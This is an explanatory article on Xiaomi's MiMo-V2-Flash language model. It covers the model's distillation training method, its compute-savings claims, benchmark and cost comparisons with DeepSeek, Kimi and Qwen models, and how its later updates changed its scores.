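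Ma and colleagues also published a shorter results table for V2-Flash. It adds IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, on which the student's score rose from 55.4 to 66.7, compared with the teacher's 68.9. The table covers only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so it leaves out BrowseComp and creative writing, the two worst results.

### The "less than 1/50" claim

In its launch post, Xiaomi wrote that MOPD needs "less than 1/50" of the computing resources of a traditional post-training pipeline to match the teachers' peak performance. Xiaomi gave no measurements or method for this figure, and the technical report doesn't repeat it.

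The best support comes from Thinking Machines, whose researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 training steps, while the first run took 70. Shorter attempts and smaller batches reduced the compute further, and the researchers estimated that the copy needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

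Other measurements show smaller savings. Thinking Machines also cites the Qwen team's result that on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920, about 10 times as many. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, MOPD needed about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts to reach the teachers' level in instruction following and software engineering. Reinforcement learning on all the subjects together needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each, roughly five to seven times as many.

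None of these comparisons includes the compute used to train the teachers. The 1/50 figure is therefore plausible for the third stage alone, compared with the reinforcement learning that came before it, but it can't describe V2-Flash's post-training as a whole, which includes training the teachers.

### What other researchers made of MOPD

Several major developers adopted the method in 2026, including those of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared the models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), whereas Xiaomi's formula compares them only for the token the student chose. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller variant that uses four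 teachers and compares their 32 most likely tokens. Xiaomi used MOPD again for MiMo-V2.5 (*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, 2026).

It is less clear whether MOPD beats simpler methods. Ma and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a scale where 0 is the student's level before training and 1 is the specialist teachers' level. MOPD scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for reinforcement learning on all subjects together and 0.82 for supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers.

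Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University argue that such comparisons are unfair to fine-tuning. They tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained only on the teachers' correct answers. Fine-tuning then recovered about as much of the teachers' skill as MOPD did. On the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours, not counting the one-time compute for generating the teachers' answers. MOPD preserved skills outside the training subjects slightly better, by 1.1 points on average.

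This seriously challenges the case for MOPD, but the models tested were far smaller than V2-Flash, and long agent tasks may give a student more chances to diverge from its teacher. Xiaomi hasn't published a comparison between MOPD and well-tuned fine-tuning on V2-Flash. Its results show that MOPD worked on most skills, but not whether a method needing less compute would have done as well.

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness. The researchers built an open version of the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, and without changes it recovered only 35.6% of the available improvement. Instruction-following tasks made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the training tokens because their answers were so short, and long answers in mathematics and code outweighed them. After the researchers rebalanced the subjects and made two related changes, recovery rose to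 83.4%.

This problem probably affected V2-Flash less. Xiaomi's published formula averages the scores within each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. On IFBench, the student made up 84% of the difference between its starting score and its teacher's, which fits this explanation.

### Safety training

The technical report covers safety only briefly, listing safety alignment among the subjects with a specialist teacher. For qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness and safety, another language model scored the answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers, and these scores served as rewards. The team doesn't publish the rubrics or describe which requests the model should refuse.

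Neither the evaluation tables nor the table of MOPD results includes a safety benchmark, so readers can't tell how much of the safety teacher's behaviour the student learned. Distillation didn't fully preserve the teachers' skills in web research and creative writing, and Xiaomi has published no evidence that it preserved safety behaviour any better.

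## How it performs against DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models

### Xiaomi's own comparison

At launch, Xiaomi compared V2-Flash with the reasoning versions of two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. These are some of the scores in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*:

| | MiMo-V2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Kimi-K2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 309B | 671B | 1,043B |
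| Active parameters | 15B | 37B | 32B |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.7 | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 | 35.7 |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | 84.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| MRCR (long-context retrieval) | 45.7 | 55.5 | 44.2 |

Terminal-Bench consists of jobs to finish at a command line, and HMMT is a mathematics contest for school students.

The team concluded that V2-Flash was "the leading open-source model for software engineering tasks". Of the three models, it was narrowly the best at fixing GitHub bugs, but not at command-line work. On SWE-bench Verified, it led DeepSeek by 0.3 points, or one or two of the 500 bugs, so the two were effectively tied. SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 bugs from projects in nine programming languages, supports the team's claim better. V2-Flash led DeepSeek by 1.5 points there and Kimi by 10.6. But DeepSeek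 led by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench, which comes closer to measuring how well models install, build and configure software, as engineers also do.

V2-Flash scored 73.4 in non-thinking mode, according to Xiaomi's January release note. That makes the result more impressive, since the DeepSeek and Kimi models reasoned before they answered. But Xiaomi probably used this mode because the December model was unreliable at calling tools in thinking mode, where only 44% of its calls succeeded by Xiaomi's later count.

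Xiaomi has published two different HMMT scores for the December model, apparently on the same contest, and doesn't explain the difference. The technical report lists 84.4, while the release note from February lists 94.2. The higher score would put V2-Flash ahead of DeepSeek instead of 8 points behind. The lower score is safer for comparisons because it comes from the same table as the rivals' scores.

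DeepSeek beat V2-Flash on nine of the table's 17 rows, lost on seven and tied on one. V2-Flash beat Kimi on nine of 16. These are strong results for a model with less than half as many active parameters as either, and they roughly justify the team's statement that V2-Flash "rivals" them.

The team also writes that V2-Flash "consistently surpasses larger full-attention models" on long texts. It beat one such model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, by 12.5 points on LongBench V2, which asks questions about long documents, and by 1.5 points on MRCR. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat V2-Flash by nearly 10 points on MRCR, but the claim doesn't cover DeepSeek-V3.2 because it uses sparse attention.

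The team acknowledges that closed models were further ahead. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro outscored V2-Flash on all 15 tests for which the table lists both models' results.

### Weak factual recall

The base model's clearest weakness was factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 20.6, compared with 27.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 35.3 for Kimi-K2. On a Chinese version of the test, the three models scored 61.5, 68.0 and 77.6, respectively.

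The team attributes this to the model's limited number of parameters, and the scores do rise with total size. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthplace by reasoning, so it must have stored the answer. On MMLU-Pro, where reasoning helps more, V2-Flash's base model led with 73.2, ahead of Kimi's 69.2 and DeepSeek's 62.1. Users with factual questions had good reason to connect V2-Flash to a search engine.

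### Outside measurements and the Qwen models

Xiaomi's table has no Qwen column. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of V2-Flash in thinking mode, and Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)* republishes Artificial Analysis's scores for a July 2025 Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

| Test | V2-Flash, by Xiaomi | V2-Flash, by Artificial Analysis | Qwen3 235B, by Artificial Analysis |
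|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 91 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3 | 84.6 | 79 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.1 | 22.8 | 15 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 95.3 | 95.0 | 53.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 30.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |

The two sets of V2-Flash scores differ by at most 2.5 points, and Artificial Analysis' are higher on three of the five tests, so Xiaomi doesn't seem to have inflated these results. Dataconomy doesn't say which part of τ²-Bench its figure covers, but it is probably the telecom part, which Artificial Analysis reports for V2-Flash. V2-Flash was a little better than the Qwen model at mathematics and science, and far better at using tools, scoring about twice as high on Terminal-Bench Hard.

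Alibaba's next large open model, Qwen3.5 397B A17B, overtook V2-Flash. On 20 March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) reported scores on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. V2-Flash scored 41, Qwen3.5 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 47. Qwen3.5 is a fair comparison because it has only 2 billion more active parameters than V2-Flash, although it has 28% more in total. The 41 is probably for V2-Flash's February version, since the article's hallucination rate for the model matches Xiaomi's figure for that update.

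LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* (2026) found a wider gap. Qwen3.5 won nine of the ten benchmarks with scores for both models, and V2-Flash won only SWE-bench Multilingual. All ten appear in Xiaomi's launch table, so the site probably used the December model's scores. The February version would have done better on some. LLM Stats also lists V2-Flash at a ninth of Qwen3.5's price per token.

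### Token use and cost

Xiaomi's launch announcement put the "inference cost" of V2-Flash at "only 2.5% of Claude's", meaning Claude Sonnet 4.5. List prices reproduce this figure exactly. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.5. For a job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, the bills would be:

Claude: 3 × $3 + $15 = $24

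V2-Flash: 3 × $0.10 + $0.30 = $0.60

The ratio is 0.60/24, or 2.5%. Xiaomi doesn't show its calculation, but price comparisons often assume three input tokens for each output token.

The calculation also assumes that both models write the same number of tokens, but V2-Flash writes a lot. If it wrote twice as many as Claude for the same job, the job would cost $0.90, or 3.75% of what it costs with Claude. With five times as many, it would cost $1.80, or 7.5%.

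V2-Flash writes long answers. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch thread, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted, that the model wrote about 150 million reasoning tokens in its test suite, making it one of the most "token-intensive" models Artificial Analysis had tested. At $0.30 per million, those tokens cost about $45 of the $53 needed to run the whole suite.

DeepSeek V3.2, V2-Flash's closest open rival, cost almost the same to run, $54. DeepSeek charged more per token, but V2-Flash's longer answers used up nearly all of its price advantage. The same suite cost $1,294 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading closed model, or about 24 times as much as with V2-Flash.

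Long reasoning also delays the answer. According to Xiaomi, the December model averaged about 27,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025. Generating that many tokens takes nearly four minutes at the 116 tokens per second that users measured on Xiaomi's service.

### What the updates changed

Xiaomi's release notes compare the three versions:

| | December | 12 January | 4 February |
|---|---|---|---|
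| SWE-bench Verified, non-thinking | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, thinking | – | 74.2 | 78.6 |
| Successful tool calls, thinking | 44% | 64% | 97% |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts, thinking | 54.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing, thinking | 86.2 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 64 | – | 72 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 27 | – | 19 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 9% | – | 52% |

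Nearly all the improvement in fixing bugs came in thinking mode. Thinking raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point in January but by 4.9 points in February, or about 25 more bugs fixed out of 500. The February score with thinking was above the 77.2 that Xiaomi listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its launch table, which made the launch claim of coding "comparable" to Sonnet's more plausible on this benchmark.

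More reliable tool calls probably explain much of this. If a task needed ten successful calls and failures were independent, the January model would finish it about 1% of the time and the February model 74%. The difference would be smaller in practice because real agents can usually retry a failed call, but the January model would still be frustrating to use, since about every third call fails.

However, Xiaomi doesn't define a successful call, and the 44% figure is hard to reconcile with the December model's 95.0% on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, which depend on tools. The failures may have occurred mostly in particular coding programs or call formats.

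*MiMo-V2-Flash (Feb 2026)*, a listing by the model reseller Opper, confirms only some of the February version's gains. The model scores 72% on IFBench, as Xiaomi reported. Compared with Artificial Analysis' December measurements, its 31% on Terminal-Bench Hard is 3 points higher and its 93% on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks is 2 points lower. The listing has no figure for SWE-bench Verified, so only Xiaomi's own report supports the largest coding gain.

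### Fewer invented facts, fewer correct answers

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, in which a model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Xiaomi reports the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, so its figures of 9% and 52% correspond to hallucination rates of 91% and 48%. Artificial Analysis also reported a hallucination rate of 48% in March.

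For every 100 questions, Xiaomi's figures work out as follows:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 27 | 66 | 7 |
| 4 February | 19 | 39 | 42 |

The update removed 27 wrong answers but also removed 8 correct ones. This is probably an improvement for most users, who can look up an answer when the model declines to give one but may not notice when it makes one up. The update didn't make the model more knowledgeable, though. The release note's summary mentions only the better non-hallucination rate, and the fall in accuracy appears only in its table.

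The test's overall index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the February figures imply a score of about −20. In March, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.5 at −8 and Qwen3.5 397B at −30. The updated V2-Flash would fall between them, still with about two wrong answers for every correct one.

### Shorter reasoning

The February update also made the model's reasoning 14% to 30% shorter:

| Benchmark | Score, December | Score, February | Tokens, December | Tokens, February |
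|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.8 | 91.1 | 26,984 | 18,879 |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 29,294 | 21,470 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.2 | 84.9 | 21,488 | 18,335 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 83.7 | 83.8 | 15,862 | 13,659 |

Xiaomi says the change maintained performance. That is true for programming and science, but both mathematics scores fell, and the reasoning shortened most on those tests. The drop on AIME equals about one of its 30 questions. At the unchanged token price, the output for an average AIME problem became 30% cheaper, and at 116 tokens per second the wait fell from nearly four minutes to under three. For most work, the lower price and shorter wait seem worth a small loss in contest mathematics.

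### Safety tests

No outside group seems to have published a test of V2-Flash's refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), political censorship or misbehaviour as an agent.

The closest comparison is in Xiaomi's *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*, which describes the company's own test of MiMo and two rival models on 500 scenarios. The test covered whether the models refused harmful requests and whether they stayed useful for reasonable ones. The report calls the rivals "Comparison Model-1" and "Comparison Model-2", so readers can't check whether Xiaomi chose weak ones. It also calls Xiaomi's model just "MiMo", so the findings may not apply to V2-Flash.

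Such gaps are common among open-weight models. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". For the study, the security company Superagent tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, especially when an automated attacker adapted its prompts to their answers. This was partly because of what their written reasoning exposed. The study didn't include any MiMo model, but V2-Flash also writes out its reasoning, so the same test would be worth running on it.

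### Where it stands in late 2026

V2-Flash scored 66 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at launch and now has an estimated score of 21, although the December weights haven't changed. Only scores from the same version of the index are comparable, because Artificial Analysis has repeatedly changed its tests. Raschka (2026), who records the scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models.

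On version 4.1.1, V2-Flash scored 32, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, according to Artificial Analysis. The Qwen model has 36 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as V2-Flash, and 3 billion active parameters, about a fifth as many. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on a single data-centre GPU, while V2-Flash's would need about four.

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 52 on the same version at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*. It has 304 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as V2-Flash, and costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026), close to what Xiaomi charged. Its download is 167 gigabytes, a little over half the size of V2-Flash's weights in FP8. A company with the hardware for V2-Flash could therefore run a model that scored 20 points higher.

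Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Flash (Reasoning)の知能、性能、料金の分析* gives V2-Flash an estimated score of 21 on version 4.3.2. On the same version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B a score of 34 and Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.5-Pro a score of 26. But the Qwen model's score came from a reasoning setting that cost $0.82 per task, compared with $0.05 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

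The latest direct comparison with Kimi is the March result, in which V2-Flash trailed K2.5 by 6 points. Moonshot has since released K2.6 and K3, so the gap has probably grown.

Xiaomi's newer models have done much better. On 21 September, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that MiMo-V2.6-Pro had become the top open-weight model on the index, scoring 46 points to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 39 and V4.1 Pro's 36. He doesn't name the index version, so these scores can't show how far V2-Flash had fallen behind. V2-Flash's more direct replacement is the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which accepts images, sound and video as well as text and costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis now recommends it to people who look up V2-Flash's February version.
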